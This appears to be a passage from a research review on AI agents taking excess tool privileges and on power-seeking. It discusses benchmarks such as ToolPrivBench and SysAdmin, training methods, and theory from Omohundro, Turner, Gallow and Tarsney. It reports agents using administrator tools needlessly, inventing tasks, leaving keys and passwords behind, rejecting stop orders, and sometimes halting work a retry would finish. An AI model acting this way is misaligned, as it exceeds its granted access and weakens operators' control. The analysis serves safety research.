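so the third tool works with a probability of only 0.26 × 0.7, or about 19%. A broad tool that doesn't depend on the same system is then much likelier to finish the task on the next call. OPUR counts the switch as an error regardless, so it partly measures how much an agent will give up to stay within narrow access.

An agent that tries the third narrow tool can still use a broad one afterwards, because the five-turn limit leaves room for both. If every call costs one cent and the broad tool always works, trying the third narrow tool first is better when the broad tool's extra risk costs more than about 4.4 cents. The earlier example put that risk at 10 cents, so the agent should try the narrow tool. But if each failed call cost a dollar, as it might while a busy website was down, the threshold would be $4.40 and the agent should switch to the broad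 tool.

The agent also sees the error messages. Many plainly describe a brief fault, and some include a request to retry, which makes a long outage less likely than the example assumes. Others give less reason to retry immediately. In one scenario, a publishing system returns an error that it is under maintenance, with a request to wait two minutes. None of the six tools lets the agent wait, so it could reasonably expect an immediate retry to fail, although the retry works in the simulation.

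OPUR also misses some unnecessary use of broad tools. An agent that tries each narrow tool once, gets three errors and then uses a broad tool doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the agent ever used a broad tool and whether it finished the task without one. The table compares their results under the benchmark's ordinary prompt with the original rates.

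| Model | OPUR, original study | OPUR, rerun | Ever used a broad tool | Finished with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
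| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 has a fairly low OPUR but used a broad tool in more scenarios than any other model here. It usually tried all three narrow tools first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest OPUR, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks with any tool. In most scenarios it tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately not used the broader tools. Many users would prefer that to a forced entry in a student database. But one retry would have completed the task, so this is also under-calling.

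Llama-3.1-8B's OPUR was 55.9% in one study and 12.9% in the other. Parkinson and colleagues ran the model on a laptop, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. A small model's OPUR may therefore depend heavily on how researchers run it.

Narrow access does more harm when nobody has checked that it is enough for the task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under a strict security policy that limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents learned of these limits only when an action failed. Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) to 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and the cost per task rose by 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 167% (Grok 4.5). Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy, which explains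 at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss. ToolPrivBench does not measure this harm, because its narrow tools can always do the job.

### Vague requests and convenient tools

Claude Sonnet 4.6's low OPUR doesn't carry over to every test. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each request, the model had to pick one of 20 *skills* (written instructions for a type of task). The skills ranged from read-only access to administrative control, and the right choice was the narrowest one sufficient for the request. The table shows how often four models failed, nearly always by picking a skill that was too broad.

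| Model | Clear requests | Wording suggests a broader scope | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 77.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 81.3% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 84.0% | 51.2% |

On clear requests, Sonnet 4.6's failure rate is close to its original OPUR of 2.6%. The high rates come from requests whose wording leaves the scope open. Some of these failures are debatable, because a user whose request sounds broad may want a broad job done. An unsure agent could ask the user, but the test required it to name a skill.

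In a second test, the models received a skill's full instructions, including its limits, and chose tools to carry out a request. When a broader tool needed fewer inputs, the ten models failed on 75% to 97.8% of requests. Li and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, so these figures mix excessive access with ordinary over-calling, such as choosing an unnecessary read-only tool. The results still suggest that a model can favour a broader tool because it is more convenient, even when no tool has failed.

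### Training agents to stay within narrow access

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, which might also make them careful with permissions. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful uses of tools.

| Model | Refused harmful requests, before | After | OPUR, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
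| Ministral-8B | 0% | 79.5% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 50.4% | 60.7% |

Both models learned to refuse, but one became slightly better at choosing narrow tools and the other became worse. This is not very surprising, because refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and enrolling a student is harmless. Choosing a narrow tool requires comparing several acceptable ways to do the task, and refusal training gives the model little practice at that.

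Training aimed at permissions worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained three small Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 runs in which a larger model compared the tools' permissions and retried after errors. They then used GRPO, the form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task, with these main rewards:

- 1 for finishing with narrow tools only
- 0.3 for trying all three narrow tools without finishing that way
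- −1 for using a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones
- 0.1 for anything else.

OPUR fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B. After training, it was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. The imitation stage was necessary, at least for the reasoning version. When Yang and colleagues trained that model with RL alone, its reward dropped almost to zero and stayed there.

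The training slightly lowered scores on other benchmarks. Qwen3-4B fell from 79.4% to 76.1% on MetaTool, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and from 95.2% to 93.3% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B lost about a point on GSM8K and nothing on MetaTool. A more serious problem is that the training could have taught the models never to use a broad tool. The test wouldn't have revealed this, because narrow tools were sufficient in every training and test scenario, and such a model would look perfect. A model can also do well on OPUR without finishing the task.

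*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each training task its own limit on access. Some tasks required the agent to write files or contact an outside service, and the reward penalised only access beyond what the task needed. After Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 1,500 such tasks, the share of runs on 500 new tasks that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks, since successful runs within the limits rose by 988 while successful runs that exceeded them fell by only 109.

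This training barely changed OPUR on ToolPrivBench under the ordinary prompt, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's situations, such as a brief error that calls for a retry. OPUR fell to 38.1% under the ordinary prompt. When the prompt also asked for least privilege, OPUR was 26.7%, compared with 41.2% for the untrained model. Learning to avoid excess permissions seems to depend on training tasks that resemble the test, much as learning to limit the number of calls did.

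### Showing agents what access each tool has

The models may choose broad tools because they aren't told which ones are broad. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The agent could still ignore the labels. In the scenario about changing an employee's manager, for example, they labelled the personnel department's ordinary form "write" with a privilege cost of 3, and a direct edit of the employee database "administer" with a privilege cost of 8.

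They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: the ordinary prompt, a least-privilege instruction, the labels, the instruction and labels together, and irrelevant labels that gave each tool's response time. The table shows how Qwen3.5-397B's runs ended.

| Condition | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool after trying all narrow ones | Finished with narrow tools only | Not finished |
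|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels halved OPUR (the first column of figures), while irrelevant labels didn't reduce it, so the content of the labels caused the drop. But the figure in the next column rose by most of the same amount. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Under the ordinary prompt, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With the labels, it tried each of the three narrow tools once, then used the same broad tool. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked.

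The labels mostly delayed the use of broad tools in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-v3.2 too. Kimi K2.5 benefited more, finishing 14.2% of tasks with only narrow tools, up from 5.5%. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone was at least as good as the combination. It raised the share of tasks finished with only narrow tools from 50.9% to 68.9% for GPT-5.2, and from 11.9% to 30.0% for Sonnet.

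The instruction had an advantage over the labels because it also told the agent to retry a failed tool, or try others with the same privileges, before using a broader one. That is the winning strategy in this benchmark, where even an agent whose only strategy was to retry once after a temporary error would do very well. Parkinson and colleagues didn't test the retry advice by itself, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from considering privilege.

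Real labels would also be less reliable than those in the experiment, which separated the narrow tools from the broad ones in every scenario. Most of the benefit remained when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random numbers in a smaller test on two Qwen3 models. But a model that follows labels will also follow false ones, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

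Labels also leave the agent with access it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub with a common kind of access token. To summarise one project's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools for that project. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix the code, which that token might not allow.

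One proposal is that an agent start with little access and request more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9. Requests would also use more units as the agent came closer to a dangerous combination: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send information out or change something. With one of the three, the number of units is multiplied by 1.5, and with two by 3. The system refuses any request that would complete the set, however much of the budget is left. The proposal is still untested, and a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so a separate system would have to enforce the limits.

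## Needless calls and power-seeking

An agent that uses an administrator's tool to enrol one student has taken more access than it needs, perhaps only because a narrower tool returned an error. But some researchers expect more capable agents to take extra access because money, computing power and permissions are useful for almost any goal. *Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task needs.

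### Why a chess robot would want money

Omohundro (2007) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors.

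The argument has three steps:

1. Resources and open options help with most goals.
2. A capable agent notices this.
3. It acts on what it notices unless something prevents it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) supports the second step by pointing out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone won't give an agent goals that people would approve of.

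Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading. Most people file a tax return because it saves them trouble, not because they feel an urge to, and they would stop if the tax were abolished. Similarly, an agent may make a tool call because it helps with the task or out of habit, and a habit can continue long after it has stopped being useful.

### Counting the goals that favour staying switched on

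Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known attempt to prove the first step, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ per move. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total from *s* − reward of *s*).

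The average is over all the goals the agent might have, where a goal assigns rewards to states. Subtracting the reward of *s* leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose every reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, the average reward. A room with two states, where the agent can stay put or move freely, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. A room with nine states has a power of 0.9.

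Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, moving towards a larger set of options is at least as good as moving towards a smaller one. To define "most", they shuffle the agent's possible rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often this holds. If a patient agent must choose between shutting down and entering the nine-state room, shutting down is best only if it has the highest reward of the ten states, which happens in one shuffle out of ten. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

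Thorstad objects that counting shuffles is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent trained with reasonable care did not get its values from a random shuffle.

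In another objection, "Dreamland" replaces the shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is true, and there is an easy way to keep agents from causing harm, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, which makes the result about shutdown much less convincing too.

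The theorem is most useful when an agent's goals are completely unknown. Developers know a good deal about what they trained a model to do, but they don't know enough to be sure what it learned.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether an agent will try to get something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk. The same comparison of benefits and drawbacks applies to a tool call.

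Gallow argues that an action's downsides are whatever the agent doesn't want, so anyone who replies that a very capable agent could get resources with few downsides is assuming something about the agent's desires.

Gallow also works out what an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. That result has little bearing on resources, which are useful only if the agent has something to do later. When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open. Suppose an agent sees four prizes, one per day, and can take that day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize is its favourite only a quarter of the time, so it waits three times out of four.

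However, a bias towards keeping choices open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a complete plan in advance will probably start by playing, because most of the plans begin that way. Gallow finds two other biases, one towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, one towards keeping one's present desires. Neither amounts to a general tendency to acquire resources.

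Thorstad puts the most weight on how strongly agents would seek power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly any want to rule the world, because they care about other things. Anyone arguing that catastrophe is likely has to show that agents would seek power to an extreme degree and accept almost any harm to people in the process. Thorstad doubts that training errors would produce such agents, partly because language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

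That answer shows that GPT-4o understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act on a long task with real tools. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool right after replying that it didn't need one.

### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. The paper describes an agent's position by the set of results the agent could bring about from it, including results that depend partly on chance. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the better position expands the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and would even accept some risk to reach it.

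If a search uses up none of an agent's resources, the information it returns takes away none of the agent's options and may add some, so the search can never reduce the agent's power in Tarsney's sense. The theory therefore suggests that an agent will search often under these conditions, and that most of those searches will be harmless. Real models fit the theory less well, because they can't always ignore a misleading page.

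Tarsney also proves that some positions can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows how much each ability is worth to two kinds of agent.

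| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes, dislikes one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome, indifferent to the rest | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither ability is simply more powerful. Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so the theory often makes no prediction.

The theory does make a prediction about an agent with a chance at almost unlimited power, which nearly any agent would find attractive. Suppose that such power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the agent's present prospects are worth 0.3. The agent should make the attempt if the chance of success is above 30%. If its present prospects are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney expects the theory to be much less informative about agents in a world with many rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

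An agent can also gain power without people losing any. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the order, and nobody is worse off. Parties compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Together, these papers support a modest version of the argument's first step. Options and resources are useful for many goals, and an agent will tend to favour them when it gives up little to get them. Whether it seeks a dangerous amount depends on its other goals, what it would lose by trying and how likely it is to succeed. The theorems don't establish any of these, so researchers have to study actual models to find out.

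### Two ways to exceed what a task needs

Over-calling and power-seeking both mean doing or taking more than the task needs, so researchers can't measure either without deciding how much the task needs. The two can also overlap. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) lists gathering unnecessary information among the common indicators of power-seeking. Taken literally, that would include looking up something the model can answer without searching, such as the capital of France.

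A needless search leaves the agent with only a few lines of text in the conversation. It may also have an ordinary cause, such as the default of calling tools that Gong and colleagues traced to the call format in the prompt. Labeling everything beyond the minimum "power-seeking" would make the serious cases hard to find among thousands of pointless searches.

Four signs help to separate the two.

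| Sign | Needless call from habit | Power-seeking | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting access | Nothing remains after the task | Keys, accounts or running programs remain | Compare the system before and after |
| Paying for access | Stops when the extra access takes more effort | Continues | Make the broad tool slower than the narrow one |
| Recurring across goals | Happens whether or not the access has a later use | Appears in different tasks when it has a later use | Tell the agent whether more tasks will follow |
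| Concealment | Shows up in the agent's own account | Missing from it, or rarer under monitoring | Compare the account with the system's logs |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A developer who asks for a permanent backup program wants it to keep running, so lasting access is suspicious only when the task doesn't call for it. A careless agent might also leave a password in a file without meaning to use it again.

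Seeking access is better evidence of power-seeking when the agent itself has to give something up to get it. A search costs the developer money, but it doesn't lower the agent's reward if training counts only right answers. In *FORTIS*, models often chose a broader tool because it needed fewer inputs. A test for power-seeking should instead make the broad tool take extra steps and give no benefit on the current task. Convenience then couldn't explain why an agent chose it.

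Recurrence is the easiest sign of power-seeking to misread, because habits recur too. A model that reopens files needlessly out of habit will do so in every project. Evaluators can distinguish the two by checking whether the behaviour changes with its usefulness. Suppose an agent saves an administrator's password on 30% of tasks when it expects more work on the same machine, and on 2% when it knows that the machine will be wiped. Habit would be a poor explanation for that difference, but it would be the better explanation if the rate were 30% in both cases.

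Concealment is serious, but an agent that is open about its actions isn't necessarily harmless. It might state that it is working to avoid being shut down. An agent might also omit an action just because its report is short, without meaning to conceal it.

### SysAdmin

Azarm and colleagues released *SysAdmin* in July 2026 to measure how often agents seek power without being told to. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through the same ten maintenance tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could see the names of the later tasks from the start. Each model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

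Every task had a harmless solution, but the agent could also increase its control. When it set up remote login, for example, it might add its own key to the administrator's account and keep access afterwards. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorised changes to the environment, and concealment.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40. The table gives the rates for each model, corrected for the judge's errors. The last column is an average score from 0 to 1 for resisting a change of goal. Azarm and colleagues don't count such resistance as power-seeking.

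| Model | Power-seeking | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate corresponds to about 22 of the 40 cases, and many of those 22 look like confusion. After finishing a task, it sometimes treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to continue, guessed what the next one involved from its name, and started work. In one run it completed a log summary, then invented a data-processing job and installed two programs for it. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. The agent went beyond its task, but the programs gave it no obvious advantage.

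The correction is rather crude because it deducts about 0.4 percentage points from every model's rate. The human reviewers looked at all 51 flagged tasks, so counting the confirmed cases for each model would have been more accurate.

It also assumes that the judge missed nothing. Reviewers first checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, and found no power-seeking. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of almost 6%, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times the number confirmed. They then checked more unflagged tasks and again found none, so the true number of misses is probably much lower. In a separate test, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination, but such blatant cases are the easiest to recognise.

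### Longer tasks and threats of termination

Models sought power on 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and on 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some of this increase is expected, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag. If the risk were the same on every turn, an 18-turn task would have about four and a half times the risk of a four-turn task, or roughly 4.5%. The rest may come from difficulty, frustration, or differences between the models. When Azarm and colleagues looked at each model separately, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a significant increase, and Gemini's may reflect more hallucination in long runs.

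In two of the four conditions, the prompt warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of its tests. If models had a strong tendency to preserve themselves, the threat should have increased power-seeking. The judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks with no threat and 7 with the threat alone. When the prompt told the model that people would review its work for shortcuts, the judge flagged 15 tasks both with and without the threat. These counts are small, but they show no sign of an overall increase.

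Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. It often checked its pass rate and went back to repair earlier failures, thinking, for example, "I'm at 69%." The judge classed this as self-preservation. The model's stated reason fits that label, but the prompt had practically asked for this behaviour, and the work was useful to the operator. Opus didn't hide its actions or give itself more permissions. In one example, the judge gave it half the full score for self-preservation because it had thought about fixing old tasks, although it never did.

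### What SysAdmin doesn't count

The low rates depend partly on what the judge was told not to flag. Early versions flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues told it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands if that was standard practice. A least-privilege test would count those commands, which is one reason *SysAdmin* can report rates near 1% while ToolPrivBench reports over-privileged tool use of up to 65%. ToolPrivBench also makes the narrow tools fail, and it tests mostly different models.

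Some of the behaviour Azarm and colleagues describe would matter under either definition. They saw models allow administrators to log in remotely, set administrator passwords, and give restricted users a full command line. Whatever the agent's reason, such changes can outlast the task and make the machine easier for anyone to take over.

*SysAdmin* also leaves little for an agent to gain. The models already had administrator rights on the test machine, which was isolated from real systems, and each run ended after ten tasks. A model that would acquire money or copy itself to other computers when the risk was low might have no reason to do anything unusual in this test.

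Excluding resistance to a change of goal has a larger effect. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work, with a code they had told it to trust in the original prompt. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include evading oversight and resisting termination, so these refusals arguably belong in the total.

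But there was some reason to doubt the alert. Opus received it as an ordinary user message, because there was no way to send a system message mid-conversation. Opus concluded that someone had stolen the code and was trying to trick it. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. It is easy to sabotage an agent that obeys every message claiming to be an emergency order, but an agent still has to obey some of them or it will be hard to stop. A fairer test would send the order through a channel that the model had good reason to trust.

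All seven models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, and Azarm and colleagues ran each at its provider's default reasoning level. The rates may differ for newer models or for the same models at other settings.

### Would training agents to call less make them safer?

A penalty on tool calls reduces the net reward for acquiring things. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each call lowers the reward by 0.05, and an agent needs three extra calls to get an administrator's password that its task doesn't require. Those calls lower the reward by 0.15, so training should discourage them unless they raise the chance of success by more than 15 percentage points. Without the penalty, any improvement would justify the extra calls. This applies Gallow's point about the cost of pursuit to training.

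Training could also shorten the runs in which most of the power-seeking occurs. CARE-PO, for instance, nearly eliminated the runs in which one model used every permitted call. If the link between long tasks and power-seeking is causal, removing such runs should reduce power-seeking.

Grok 4 Fast shows what restraint might look like. It tended to give up on a hard task after four or five turns and averaged about four commands per task. Reviewers confirmed no cases of power-seeking, and Azarm and colleagues report that it never opened the test files, so it couldn't cheat by copying from them. But it completed at most 43% of its tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 75% to 81% with a power-seeking rate of about 1%, so a model doesn't have to give up early to behave fairly well.

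A penalty per call can also encourage an agent to use more access than it needs, because the penalty doesn't depend on how much access each call uses. Suppose a narrow tool fails once and works on the second try, while a broad tool works immediately. HDPO's reward for making fewer calls gives a correct result 1/2 after one call and 1/3 after two, so it would train the agent to prefer the broad tool, which is the wrong choice on ToolPrivBench.

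Over a series of tasks, a penalty on calls can even give an agent a reason to keep access permanently. Suppose each of ten tasks takes two calls to obtain temporary permission. At a penalty of 0.05 per call, those 20 calls reduce the reward by 1.0. An agent that uses one additional call on the first task to create a permanent key needs only three calls, for a total penalty of 0.15. If the reward covers the whole series, the agent therefore loses less of it by creating the key. Omohundro expects advanced agents to acquire resources and to use them efficiently, and this example shows how efficiency can lead an agent to acquire resources.

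The charge also has the least effect on the decisions with the highest stakes. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 should try for near-absolute power if its chance of success is above 30%. Three extra calls at 0.05 each would raise that threshold only to 45%. A charge large enough to deter such an attempt would also stop the agent from making most useful calls.

Training an agent to avoid needless calls may not make it seek less power. It may learn not to search for facts it knows and still be just as likely to keep a password. Such training has had mixed results on new questions, and Tu and Tu's training on access limits barely changed how often their model chose broad tools on ToolPrivBench.

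Penalizing access would be more direct. The reward could deduct a small amount for each call, a larger amount for permissions beyond what the task needs, and a further amount for any key, account or program that the agent leaves behind without being asked. The last deduction would remove the advantage of the permanent key if it were more than 0.85, the amount the key saves over the ten tasks. As with the number of calls, somebody would first have to decide what access each task needs, and an agent might learn to hide what it had kept.

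Researchers could test both approaches by training three copies of the same model, one rewarded only for success, one penalized for each call, and one penalized for excess access. They would then give each copy a series of tasks in which a permanent key would save many calls, and the same series with a warning that the machine will be wiped after every task. If the copy penalized for each call created more keys than the others in the first series but not in the second, the penalty would have given it a reason to seek lasting access.
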